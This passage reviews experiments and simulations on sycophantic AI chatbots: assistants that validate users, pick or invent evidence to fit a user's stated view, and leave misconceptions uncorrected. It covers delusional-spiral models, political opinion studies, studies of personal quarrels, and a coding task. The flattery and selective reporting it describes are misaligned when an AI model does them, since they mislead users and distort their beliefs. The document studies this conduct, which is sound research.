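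Confirming examples left people about 30 points more confident than disconfirming ones did, a difference of roughly one standard deviation (d = 1.04). The difference was nearly as large among people who never found the rule, whose confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming examples and fell by 15.8 with disconfirming ones. The confirming chatbot misled people even though every set of numbers it gave fit the rule.

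The evidence that confirming examples stop people from finding the truth is weaker. As Batista and Griffiths had predicted before the experiment, the discovery rate was lower with the confirming chatbot than with the disconfirming one. The difference was 5.7 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 14.5 points lower to 2.9 points higher. The rate with the default chatbot was 8.2 points lower than with the disconfirming one, which was significant only on a one-sided test (p = .043).

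The fivefold difference between random examples and the default chatbot has much stronger statistical support, at 23.6 points with an interval from 13.2 to 34.0, though this comparison was exploratory. Random examples may have helped more than disconfirming ones because they ruled out more wrong guesses at once. Batista and Griffiths give 2-8-14 as an example that contradicts "goes up by two", but those numbers still increase in equal steps, so a participant could switch to "goes up in equal steps", which is also too narrow. A random set such as 40-6-18 would rule out both guesses.

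Uneven dropout could have distorted the confidence results, but probably not by much. In the random group, 16.1% of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. People who found the random examples baffling may have been more likely to leave. But even if everyone who left had finished as sure as they began, the random group's confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points on average.

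A bigger problem is that more than nine-tenths of the 62-point confidence gap between the default chatbot and the random examples comes from the random group losing confidence. The default group gained only 5.4 points. That gain was statistically significant but small (d = 0.24), and no group did the task without an AI, so some of it could come from spending three rounds on the puzzle. People could also change their guess between rounds, so the ratings measure how sure they were of their current guess, which wasn't always the belief they started with.

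It is also uncertain whether the default chatbot was being sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths take its similar effect on confidence and discovery as a sign that it behaved like the confirming chatbot. But a model might offer 8-10-12 whatever the participant had guessed, because it is the obvious way to continue 2-4-6. The researchers list several possible reasons for the default behavior, including training on human ratings and a tendency to produce the most natural continuation.

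The task was also abstract and lasted about five minutes, with nothing at stake. Most people have no prior opinion about a number rule, and "even numbers going up by two" is too narrow rather than completely wrong. Batista and Griffiths think the effect could be weaker for political or social beliefs because people hold them more firmly, or stronger because developers train models to avoid giving offense on such subjects.

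### How a small doubt can grow

The number game had three rounds, but people can talk to an assistant about the same subject for hours. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations of 100 rounds. In their example, the user is unsure whether vaccines are safe, and in fact they are. Each round has four steps:

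1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random according to her current belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that view 60% of the time.
2. The bot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, such as two news headlines. Because vaccines are safe, each headline has a 60% chance of being favorable and a 40% chance of being unfavorable.
3. The bot reports one headline. Usually an impartial bot would pick either at random and report it truthfully. With probability π, however, the bot responds sycophantically and reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it has to invent it.
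4. The user updates her belief with Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot is impartial.

The user starts out 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous. If they were, the chances of favorable and unfavorable headlines would be reversed, so each unfavorable report multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by 1.5, and each favorable one divides them by 1.5. One unfavorable report makes her 60% sure, a second 69% and a third 77%. She passes 99% once she has heard 12 more unfavorable reports than favorable ones. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral, because someone that sure might act on the belief, for example by canceling a vaccination.

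They ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π. With an impartial bot, catastrophic spirals were very rare, and the model's probabilities imply a rate below 0.8%. The rate was significantly higher even when the bot was sycophantic 10% of the time, and it reached 50% when the bot was always sycophantic. In that case, the user's reports contain no information about vaccines, so she is as likely to become certain of the falsehood as of the truth. Batista and Griffiths's derivation has the same kind of split.

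The feedback comes from step 1. If p is the user's belief that vaccines are dangerous, the chance that the next report is unfavorable is

0.4 × (1 − π) + π × p

When π is 0.5, the next report is more likely to be unfavorable than favorable once she is more than 60% sure of the false belief. Two unfavorable reports at the start are enough to make her that sure. When π is 0.1, the chance of an unfavorable report never exceeds 46%, so reports tend to bring her back to the truth, and a spiral requires a long run of bad luck. For a false belief to sustain itself, π must be above about 0.17.

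*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) found a similar threshold in a different mathematical model. The model multiplies how strongly the assistant echoes the user by how much the user likes being flattered. Above a certain value of this product, a slight initial leaning can grow into a fixed conviction, although strong enough outside evidence can still reverse it. Below that value, the user's own skepticism prevents this. Neither model includes outside evidence that a user might come across by chance, such as in a talk with a doctor, unless the researchers add it.

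Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that invented reports at random, regardless of what the user had said. It caused some catastrophic spirals, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic bot at every value of π above zero, because random inventions don't become more one-sided as the user's belief grows.

In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, half of the users didn't become certain of the falsehood even when the bot was always sycophantic, and spirals were rarer when users began with more confidence in the truth. The results don't show that a spiral is "structurally guaranteed" whatever the user's initial skepticism, as United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* says they do.

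The value of π for a real assistant is also hard to estimate. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements of 50% to 70% across leading models in 2025 as a rough guide. But the rate depends on the subject, and assistants usually resist plain falsehoods. A well-known fact such as the safety of vaccines may therefore be a poor example of where spirals are likely. Personal quarrels, speculative theories and business ideas are better examples.

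Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist. They argue that if even she can be fooled, we shouldn't be surprised when real people are. She is an upper limit in how well she reasons, but not in how well she guards against trusting the bot too much. She believes that every report is honest and updates her beliefs fully on each one, while many real users partly ignore what a chatbot tells them. Someone who is stubborn for no good reason could therefore resist a sycophantic bot better than she does.

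### When the bot tells only the truth

Developers can reduce invented claims by having an assistant look up documents and cite them. Chandra and colleagues modeled this with a bot that could report only real headlines but could choose the one that suited the user. Users saw only true information for 100 rounds.

Catastrophic spirals became much rarer, but their rate still rose with π and was significantly higher than with an impartial bot even when π was 10%. The bot could support a user who was worried about vaccines by mentioning a child's severe allergic reaction and leaving out the study that found no link between vaccines and autism. She would take the allergic reaction as a random piece of news, not realizing that the bot had picked it for her.

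The rule against inventing claims helps in the simulation partly because the bot has few headlines to choose from. At least one of the two headlines is unfavorable in 64% of rounds. In the other 36%, both are favorable, so the bot has to report good news about vaccines even to a user who fears them. As a result, a false belief can sustain itself only if π is above about 42%, compared with 17% for the bot that invents reports.

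If the truthful bot had ten headlines to choose from instead of two, it would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one unfavorable one, and could support the user's fear almost as reliably as a bot that lies. Real assistants can draw on far more than ten facts about most subjects, so the simulation probably overstates how well users are protected when an assistant is accurate but selective.

### When the user expects flattery

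The other remedy Chandra and colleagues tested was to inform the user. Their informed user knows exactly how a sycophantic bot chooses its reports, but not how often the bot is sycophantic. She starts by treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and after each round she updates her beliefs about both the vaccines and the bot.

The reasoner can detect sycophancy because the bot's reports tend to match whatever she has just said. If they match too often, she concludes that the bot is unreliable and gives its reports little weight. This protects her from the false belief, but she learns little and her confidence stays near 50%. If the bot seems mostly impartial, she takes its reports seriously and usually moves toward the truth.

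Catastrophic spirals were much rarer among informed simulated users. PPC Land's *Always-sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* (2026) notes that the chart for these users stops at 1.5%, while the one for naive users goes up to 60%. The rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial bot when π, the share of replies that were sycophantic, was between 0.1 and 0.5. It declined from 0.6 upward because constant flattery is easy to detect.

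When the researchers combined the two remedies, the rate remained significantly above the impartial bot's for π of 0.2 or more. For informed users, the truthful bot was more dangerous than bots that invented reports. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selected facts leave fewer signs of sycophancy. A bot that invents reports can agree with the user every time, but a truthful bot sometimes has to contradict her, which makes it look impartial.

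They compare these results to a well-known problem in economics called Bayesian persuasion. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. A prosecutor can choose a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. This test incriminates 60% of defendants. Half of them are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. The judge knows exactly how the test works and is right about the probabilities, but the prosecutor still gets twice as many convictions as there are guilty defendants.

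The result for informed users is less alarming than the one for naive users. If a reasoner starts at 50% and has an accurate picture of the bot, she can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most 1 in 99 conversations, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considered possible. No bot can exceed this limit by choosing its reports more cleverly. Most of the danger in Chandra and colleagues' model comes from not expecting sycophancy at all, though they are right that even a fraction of a percent could mean many people when a billion use chatbots.

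Real people who know about sycophancy may not correct for it as the careful reasoner does. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some users who noticed sycophancy became skeptical, while others accepted or even liked it. Some people in documented cases of delusion also suspected that their chatbot was flattering them but still believed it.

Informed users may still mislead other people. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) extended the model so that the user talks to a friend after talking to the bot. At a high rate of sycophancy, about 45% of naive users became deluded and almost no informed ones did. But informed users passed on 85% to 95% as much distortion to their friends as naive users did. When the bot was always sycophantic, ten rounds of conversation with a naive user shifted the friend's belief by about 10%.

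Konigsberg suggests this happens because moderate views sound reasonable, so friends don't question them. A simpler explanation is that the model measures distortion as the difference between the friend's belief and what it would have been if the user had talked to an impartial bot. An informed user who distrusts a sycophantic bot stays undecided, so she has less to teach her friend. Fifty people certain of the truth and fifty certain of the opposite give their friends the same mix of information, on average, as a hundred undecided people. So in this model, much of what informed users pass on is probably a lack of knowledge rather than a false belief.

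## How much surer do people become after talking with a validating chatbot?

In the largest experiments with a control group, a short chat with a validating chatbot made people about four percentage points more certain of a political opinion. Studies of personal quarrels report much larger differences, but they compare people who received AI approval for their behavior with people who received disapproval. In a technical task with right answers, a sycophantic chatbot mostly left students' mistakes in place and did not clearly strengthen them.

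### Political opinions

Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants rated their support for a policy and their certainty, both before and after a short conversation with an AI. According to Hedrih, the first experiment had 1,083 Americans talk with GPT-4o about gun control or, in the control group, about pets. The second had 1,019 participants, used GPT-5 and covered three other political topics. The third had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

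According to Iyer's *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (2025), the validating chatbot raised certainty by 4.04 percentage points and extremity by 2.68. Someone who began 70% certain would end up about 74% certain. The disagreeing chatbot lowered certainty, and it lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. A study that compared only these two chatbots would have found a 4.96-point difference in extremity, nearly twice the effect of validation alone. GPT-4o without instructions did not significantly raise extremity, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

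In the third experiment, the researchers tested whether people respond to the validation itself or to the one-sided facts that usually come with it. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the participant's view, while others validated or disagreed without giving any. People ended up more extreme after talking to the validating chatbot than to the disagreeing one when the chatbots gave facts, but the difference was not significant when they gave none. How much people enjoyed the conversation depended mainly on whether the chatbot validated them.

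This fits the number-rule experiment by Batista and Griffiths. But the comparison Iyer describes is between validating and disagreeing chatbots, so part of the difference may come from opposing facts that made people more moderate. Any effect of validation without facts on how extreme people's views were was too small for the experiment to detect, but that doesn't prove validation without facts has no effect.

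After talking to a validating chatbot about public policy, participants also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The chatbot's agreement on one subject seems to have improved their opinion of themselves more generally.

Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in how much surer people became after talking with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: accuracy-focused, default, mildly sycophantic and strongly sycophantic. Each of the 200 participants discussed three policy topics with one version, and discussions averaged 3.4 exchanges. Overall, confidence rose by an average of 0.38 of a point on a five-point scale.

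On a scale from 1 to 5, a rise of 0.38 is nearly 10% of the range. Relative to the scale, that is more than twice the four-point effect in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues. Some of the rise could come from putting an opinion into words, which earlier research found makes people feel clearer about it. Some could come from learning about the topic or from answering the same question twice. Naveed and Fain had no group that didn't chat, so they can't separate these explanations.

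The rise also suggests that some of the four-point increase in certainty came from discussing the policy, which the pet conversation didn't control for. Discussion alone doesn't seem to explain the increase in extremity, since people who discussed gun control with the uninstructed chatbot didn't become significantly more extreme.

The two sets of results are compatible. An effect of four percentage points would be only about 0.16 of a point on Naveed and Fain's scale, and with about 50 people per version, their study was probably too small to detect it.

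They did find a difference in how often people became less confident.

| Version of the assistant | Discussions after which confidence fell | Discussions after which opinion moved away from neutral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy-focused | 13.9% | 19.0% |
| Default | 3.6% | 28.3% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 7.0% | 28.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9.7% | 26.4% |

Confidence fell in roughly 21 of about 150 discussions with the accuracy-focused version, compared with 5 of about 150 with the default one. The odds of a fall were therefore about five times as high with the accuracy-focused version (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 13.6). The interval is wide because falls were rare. The overall test across the four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = .056).

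Confidence fell more often with the strongly sycophantic version than with the default, the opposite of what we would expect if more affirmation protected confidence better. That difference could easily be chance. There is better evidence that an assistant willing to disagree sometimes makes people less sure.

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) also found that disagreement had the larger effect. Participants talked with one of three types of chatbot before discussing an issue with another person, and the type that opposed their views shifted their opinions the most. A reinforcing chatbot has less room to produce a visible change because it pushes people in the direction they already lean.

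### Who was right in a quarrel

The largest reported effects come from Cheng and colleagues, who studied 2,405 people in three experiments. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the writer in one of four Reddit quarrels. Reddit readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Participants read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the Reddit readers. They then wrote to the other person in the quarrel and rated how much they were "in the right" on a seven-point scale.

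In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. One version of the AI affirmed their actions and the other disapproved of them.

| Experiment | People | Difference in feeling "in the right" (95% confidence interval) | Difference in willingness to repair the relationship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 points (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 points |
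| Imagined quarrel, with the reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 points (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 points |
| Real quarrel, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.03 points (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 points |

The replies also seem to have affected what participants were willing to say to the other person, as well as their answers on a scale. In an exploratory analysis of their letters to that person, 75% of people who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

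These differences measure the gap between approval and disapproval. Cheng and colleagues also express them as percentages of the disapproved group's rating (62%, 43% and 25%), which is enough to estimate each group's average. Affirmed participants averaged about 5.3, 5.1 and 5.2 in the three experiments, almost the same each time. Participants who received disapproval averaged about 3.3, 3.6 and 4.2.

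So the effect was smaller in real quarrels mainly because people who were told they had been wrong still felt fairly right. They may have resisted criticism of their own behavior more than criticism of an imagined person's behavior. They may also have known things in their favor that the chatbot didn't.

The share of the live chat's one-point gap that came from affirmation depends on how people would have rated themselves without talking to anyone. Affirmation would account for the whole gap if their average rating would have been 4.2, and for none of it if the average would have been 5.2.

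The researchers considered adding neutral replies, but found that people often took them as implicit approval. An assistant that avoids judging a user may therefore still leave her feeling endorsed. A group that received no reply would have avoided this problem. Conlon and Schwardmann's 30-task experiment included such a group, though it studied different decisions.

Opinions about quarrels probably change more easily than opinions about politics, even allowing for the missing control group. The one-point gap in the live chats is about 17% of the seven-point scale's range. The comparable gap in extremity between the validating and disagreeing chatbots on political topics was about 5 percentage points. People have often held their view on gun control for years, whereas participants in the imagined quarrels had learned of the dispute a few minutes earlier. Earlier research on agreement also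 found larger changes in confidence when people had little evidence of their own. However, the two measures differ because being "in the right" is a judgment about one's own behavior.

Besides giving a different verdict, affirming replies were significantly less likely than disapproving ones to mention the other person or consider their perspective. Participants who felt more in the right may have been responding to the approval, to the missing perspective, or to both. The missing perspective resembles the one-sided facts in the political experiments.

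In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI wrote all of them. People rated the supposedly human replies as better and more trustworthy, but the supposed source, like a warm tone, made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

None of this directly shows that affirmation made people surer of something false. Some participants in the real quarrels may have been in the right, in which case affirmation would have made them more accurate.

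### Mistakes in a technical task

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested beliefs that were clearly right or wrong. Twenty-four undergraduates with basic knowledge of machine learning each tried to fix two programs that predicted things from data, such as whether someone has a high income. The researchers had planted four errors in each program, including data with ten times as many examples of one group as of the other.

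Students worked on one program with a sycophantic chatbot and on the other with a less sycophantic one, in varied order. For each program, the procedure had four steps:

1. The student looked at the program and wrote down what might be wrong with it.
2. The student rated 12 statements about the program, half of them true, from −100 (certainly false) through 0 (unsure) to 100 (certainly true).
3. The student spent 10 to 15 minutes improving the program with the chatbot's help.
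4. The student rated the same 12 statements again.

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate AI model, which had the solutions, identified the student's misconceptions and passed them to whichever chatbot was answering. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to support the student's beliefs. The other had no such instructions and tended to correct the misconceptions it received.

The researchers scored beliefs by confidence-weighted accuracy, the average rating after reversing the sign for false statements. For example, a student who rates a true statement 60 and a false one 40 scores (60 − 40)/2 = 10. If the chatbot then raises a doubt and she lowers her rating of the false statement to 10, her score rises to 25. She still believes the false statement, so the number of statements she has right doesn't change.

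Students' confidence-weighted accuracy, adjusted for their earlier ratings, was 21.6 points lower after talking with the sycophantic chatbot than after talking with the less sycophantic one. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly. The less sycophantic chatbot made students less sure of their wrong beliefs or surer of the right alternatives, often without changing which side they were on.

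In a study by Bo and colleagues, students who started with wrong beliefs improved significantly with the less sycophantic chatbot. With the sycophantic one, their confidence in those beliefs did not change significantly in either direction (p = .77). Neither chatbot significantly changed confidence in beliefs that were already correct. Students also rated the two chatbots similarly on whether they had made them "more confident in my ideas". Bo and colleagues conclude that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions, but their data show only that the sycophantic chatbot failed to correct them, not that it made students more confident in them.

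People can still do worse at a task when a chatbot fails to correct their mistakes. Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in their program's predictions with the less sycophantic chatbot, but 5% with the sycophantic one, which was not distinguishable from no improvement. They brought misconceptions to both chatbots at similar rates and relied on both about equally, but they spent significantly more time following unhelpful advice from the sycophantic one. One student, who said afterward, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot", got confirmation of a mistaken idea, took it as a sign of being on the right track, and spent several exchanges trying to repair irrelevant code.

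Correction didn't always work. Another student believed that a program wasn't overfitting (learning quirks of its training data that don't apply elsewhere). The less sycophantic chatbot said directly that the program was overfitting, but the student ignored the suggested fix, kept the belief and rated the chatbot as less reliable for disagreeing.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment had only 24 students, all from one university. The 21.6-point estimate also seems to apply to students who used AI less often, because the researchers' statistical model implies a gap of only about 4 points among frequent users. The less sycophantic chatbot was given a description of the student's misconceptions, generated by another model with access to the solutions. An ordinary assistant without this help would miss some of those misconceptions, so it would differ less from the sycophantic chatbot.

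*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also used claims with right answers and had 123 participants. The AI changed people's confidence about as much when it argued for false claims as when it argued for true ones, and the difference was not significant. This suggests that people had trouble telling good advice from bad, but because the AI was trying to persuade them of assigned answers, the study doesn't test whether agreement makes people surer of a mistake they already believe.

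### Agreement with and without compliments

Affirmation usually combines agreement with praise. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) varied the two separately while 224 Americans discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot first gave a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. It then either argued only for that opinion or continued to present both sides. In each case, its tone was either complimentary or neutral.

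Participants' attitudes toward self-driving cars did not change significantly overall. Most participants moved by no more than one point on a seven-point scale, and those who started at either end moved least. The researchers measured attitudes rather than certainty, so participants could have become surer without changing their ratings.

Sun and Wang also looked at how many people with a positive or negative view kept it or strengthened it.

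| Chatbot | How authentic it seemed, from 1 to 7 | People who kept or strengthened their view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed, neutral tone | 4.09 | 72.9% |
| Agreed, complimentary tone | 3.55 | 67.9% |
| Presented both sides, neutral tone | 3.71 | 57.1% |
| Presented both sides, complimentary tone | 4.03 | 60.4% |

The 72.9% in the last column includes everyone whose attitude stayed the same, so it isn't the share of people who became more extreme. The average change was slightly smaller with the agreeing chatbots (0.34 and 0.40 of a point) than with the balanced ones (0.45 for both). Agreement may therefore have kept more people from changing their attitudes without making those attitudes more extreme. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers advise caution about the size of these effects.

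The results for authenticity are stronger. Participants found agreement more authentic than balance when the chatbot was neutral, but less authentic when it also paid compliments. This interaction was statistically significant (p = .033), and in the researchers' analysis perceived authenticity also affected trust. The pattern fits older research in which people discounted agreement when they suspected a motive for it. One participant who got neutral agreement thought the chatbot agreed because "I was making good points", not because it was programmed to. Some who got agreement with compliments compared the chatbot to a "yes man".

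This is consistent with the finding that a warm tone left people's judgments of their quarrels unchanged. Cheng and colleagues also found that affirmation increased moral trust, meaning trust in the AI's integrity, and that a warm tone significantly reduced this gain. So friendliness made affirmation seem less sincere in both studies, but in the quarrels this had no detectable effect on how right people felt.

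Sun and Wang's design could have exaggerated the effect of compliments, because their agreeing chatbot started out balanced and then took the participant's side, which may have made its agreement look more calculated than usual. It could also have hidden the effect, because participants barely noticed the difference in tone. They rated the complimentary chatbots 4.97 out of 7 for being complimentary and the neutral ones 4.81.

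### Which chatbots people trusted and preferred

People generally preferred chatbots that didn't challenge them. In the political experiments, participants enjoyed validating chatbots more and chose them over disagreeing ones. They saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, even though both had instructions to take a side, either for or against the participant's view.

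In the studies of quarrels, affirmation raised trust in the AI's competence by 6% to 8% and trust in its integrity by 6% to 9%, compared with disapproval. It also made people 13% more willing to return with similar questions. Participants often described the affirming AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and people who see an assistant this way have little reason to discount its agreement.

Naveed and Fain's results suggest that people dislike disagreement more than they value extra flattery. On five-point scales, participants rated the accuracy-focused version 3.66 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. The accuracy-focused version also scored lower than the default for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default on any of these measures.

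Those ratings did not reflect how reliable the versions were. In a separate benchmark, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-focused version ended with the right answer in 81.9% of cases, compared with 59.6% for the default and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version. Participants in the opinion study never saw this test and had no correct answers to check their assistant against, so they didn't knowingly choose the less accurate one. Naveed and Fain also varied the assistant's tone along with how much it agreed, so they can't say whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the assistant expressed it.

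The preference for agreeable assistants was weaker when people had a task to complete. In a second study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the quality of the final drafts did not differ significantly. The students in Bo and colleagues' experiment rated the sycophantic and less sycophantic chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, but they felt more engaged with the less sycophantic one and thought they had improved their program more with it.

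Most of those students didn't recognize the sycophancy. When asked to compare the two chatbots, 12 of the 24 reported no difference and 5 mentioned unrelated differences, such as formatting. The other 7 described something like agreeableness or a lack of alternative ideas. Some students said the sycophantic chatbot had been less useful because they had asked it poor questions.

### Personalization and lasting effects

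None of these trials isolated the effect of personalization. In the live chats, affirmed and unaffirmed people received similar amounts of personal content. To measure what personalization adds, researchers would have to vary affirmation and personal information independently. Two groups would be told their view was right, one by an assistant with access to their jobs, habits and past conversations, and the other by an assistant without it. Two more groups would receive balanced or critical replies, again one with the personal information and one without.

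Personal information made political arguments only slightly more persuasive, so a trial of personalized affirmation might find that it adds little to the effect of any one affirming reply. Personalization could still matter by making chatbots agree with users more often, as stored memories often do.

These experiments also measured beliefs soon after one session, so they can't show whether the extra certainty lasts. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* followed people for longer, but it concerned relationships and intellectual humility rather than certainty about a particular belief.

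The table compares the main effects. The scales and comparison groups differ, so the numbers can't be ranked directly.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Main result | Was there a right answer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rathje and colleagues | Validating chatbot and a chat about pets | Certainty 4.0 percentage points higher, extremity 2.7 higher | No |
| Naveed and Fain | Four versions of one assistant | Confidence rose by 0.38 of a point out of 5 overall, with no significant difference between versions | No |
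| Cheng and colleagues, imagined quarrels | Affirming and disapproving replies | "In the right" 2.07 and 1.55 points higher out of 7 | No, only a majority verdict |
| Cheng and colleagues, real quarrels | Affirming and disapproving chatbots | "In the right" 1.03 points higher out of 7 | No |
| Sun and Wang | Agreeing and balanced chatbots, with and without compliments | No significant overall change in attitudes; no measure of certainty | No |
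| Bo and colleagues | Sycophantic and less sycophantic chatbots | Confidence-weighted accuracy 21.6 points lower on a scale from −100 to 100 | Yes |
| Batista and Griffiths | Confidence before and after confirming examples | 9.5 points higher out of 100 | Yes |

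## Does an ordinary assistant push people further than no assistant at all?

For most decisions, an ordinary assistant probably doesn't push people further toward the choice they already favor. In an experiment with 1,510 Americans and 30 kinds of decision, a short chat moved people slightly away from their first leaning, even though the assistant mostly argued for it. But the chat also made people more confident in what they decided, and the results don't show whether this included people who were wrong.

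### From first leaning to final choice

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the experiment in March 2026. Each participant did ten tasks, drawn at random from a set of 30 that economists had used before. The tasks included dividing savings between a bank account and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, and deciding how much to pay for two bags of coffee. Seven of the 30 tasks had an objectively correct answer.

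The researchers randomly assigned each participant's tasks to no chat, a chat with a default-like assistant, or a chat with a more sycophantic one, and every participant experienced all three. Both assistants ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and were instructed to be friendly and brief. The more sycophantic one was also instructed to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

One of the tasks was the dictator game, a standard test of generosity. The participant has $3 and decides how much to send to a stranger. Whatever she sends doubles, but there is a 10% chance that it never arrives. After answering two comprehension questions, she says whether she leans toward sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". Suppose she picks the second.

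If the task comes without a chat, she goes straight to her final decision. Otherwise, a chat window opens with a prewritten message that describes the game and states her leaning. She can edit the message, though only about 14% of people did. The conversation lasts two and a half to four minutes, and the assistant typically writes four or five short messages. The assistant might say that doubling makes her gift go further, or warn her that the money could disappear.

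She then chooses an amount, say $2. She rates how certain she is that her best decision is between $1.90 and $2.10, and how certain she is that the right amount is above $1.50. She also guesses how many other participants sent more than $1.50, rates the chat, and says whether she would like the same chatbot again. At the end of the study, the researchers pick one of her ten tasks at random and carry out her decision, so she may give up real money.

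### Agreeable advice brought people closer together

The default-like assistant was sycophantic. The researchers listed arguments for each side of every task and had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, mark which ones came up in each of about 10,000 chats. On average, 62% of the arguments that the default-like assistant raised favored the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic assistant.

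People who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together with the default-like assistant than without a chat. If the assistant's agreement had pushed them further in the direction they favored, they should have ended up further apart. Without a chat, the two groups' final choices differed by 1.03 standard deviations on average. The assistant lowered the choices of people who had leaned toward the higher option by 0.113 standard deviations and raised the choices of the others by 0.103, which shrank the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth.

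The more sycophantic assistant left the gap in people's choices almost unchanged compared with no chat. The estimated change was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.10 to +0.04. However, the extra sycophancy removed most of the convergence that the default-like assistant produced.

The 0.22 figure may exaggerate how much the default-like assistant changed people's thinking. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so anyone who wavered could only switch to the other one. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices there with ratings of how certain people were about which option was better, the convergence fell to 0.13.

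Choices moved closer together in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the change was at least marginally significant in ten. Only the coffee task showed a marginally significant move apart. The effect did not differ significantly between types of task, but in moral tasks such as the dictator game the estimate was only −0.07, and the true effect could easily be zero. These tasks are the most similar to the personal quarrels in which Cheng and colleagues found large effects.

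*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) reports a similar experiment in which participants decided on a donation after talking with an AI, talking with another person or receiving no advice. Participants found the AI more convincing, trustworthy and sycophantic than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three conditions. However, comparing average donations could miss an effect if some people gave more and others gave less. In the 30-task experiment, the average choice hardly changed because the shifts in the two groups nearly canceled out.

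### Surer of the decision, or surer of the first leaning?

The table shows each assistant's effect compared with no chat, in standard deviations. The estimates adjust for differences between people and between tasks, which changes the convergence from 0.22 to 0.21.

| Outcome | Default-like assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap in final choices between people with opposite leanings | −0.21 | −0.04 (not significant) |
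| Gap in how sure they were that the best choice was on the higher side | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.12 |
| Size of errors on objective tasks | −0.12 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Certainty about the final answer, objective tasks | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Certainty about the final decision, subjective tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 |

Both assistants made people surer of their final decisions. On subjective tasks, the more sycophantic assistant raised certainty over 50% more than the default-like one did, a clearly significant difference. On objective tasks, the two increases did not differ significantly.

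These effects are modest. In the number-rule experiment, confidence had a standard deviation of about 29 points out of 100. If certainty varied as much here, the increases would be roughly 4 to 6 points, similar to the 4-point rise that Rathje and colleagues found for political opinions.

People can become surer of a final decision without becoming surer of the view they started with. Someone who leaned toward sending $2.50, heard about the risk and settled on $2 might be more certain of the $2 than she would have been of the $2.50. This may be what happened with the default-like assistant. It raised certainty but did not significantly change the gap between the two groups' confidence that the best choice was on the higher side.

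The more sycophantic assistant did widen that gap. In the dictator game, for example, this would mean that people who leaned toward a large gift became surer that the right amount was above $1.50, while people who leaned toward a small one became surer that it was below. This result is the experiment's best evidence that affirmation can strengthen a view someone already holds. The researchers would have missed it if they had measured only choices.

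Some of the extra certainty may have come from discussing the task for three minutes rather than from affirmation. The discussion itself can't easily explain the difference between the two assistants, since both discussions were about the same length. That difference, 0.07 standard deviations on subjective tasks, is therefore the better estimate of what additional sycophancy contributed.

### Were people who got the answer wrong surer too?

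One of the objective tasks shows how an assistant could support a mistake using only true statements. There are two bags of marbles. The red bag contains 60% red marbles and the blue bag 40%. Someone picks a bag, with the blue one twice as likely, and draws a red marble from it. It is tempting to think that this was probably the red bag, but the chance is only

(1/3 × 0.6) / (1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.4) = 43%

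A sycophantic assistant could truthfully tell a person who favors the red bag that red marbles are more common there, without mentioning that the blue bag was more likely to be picked.

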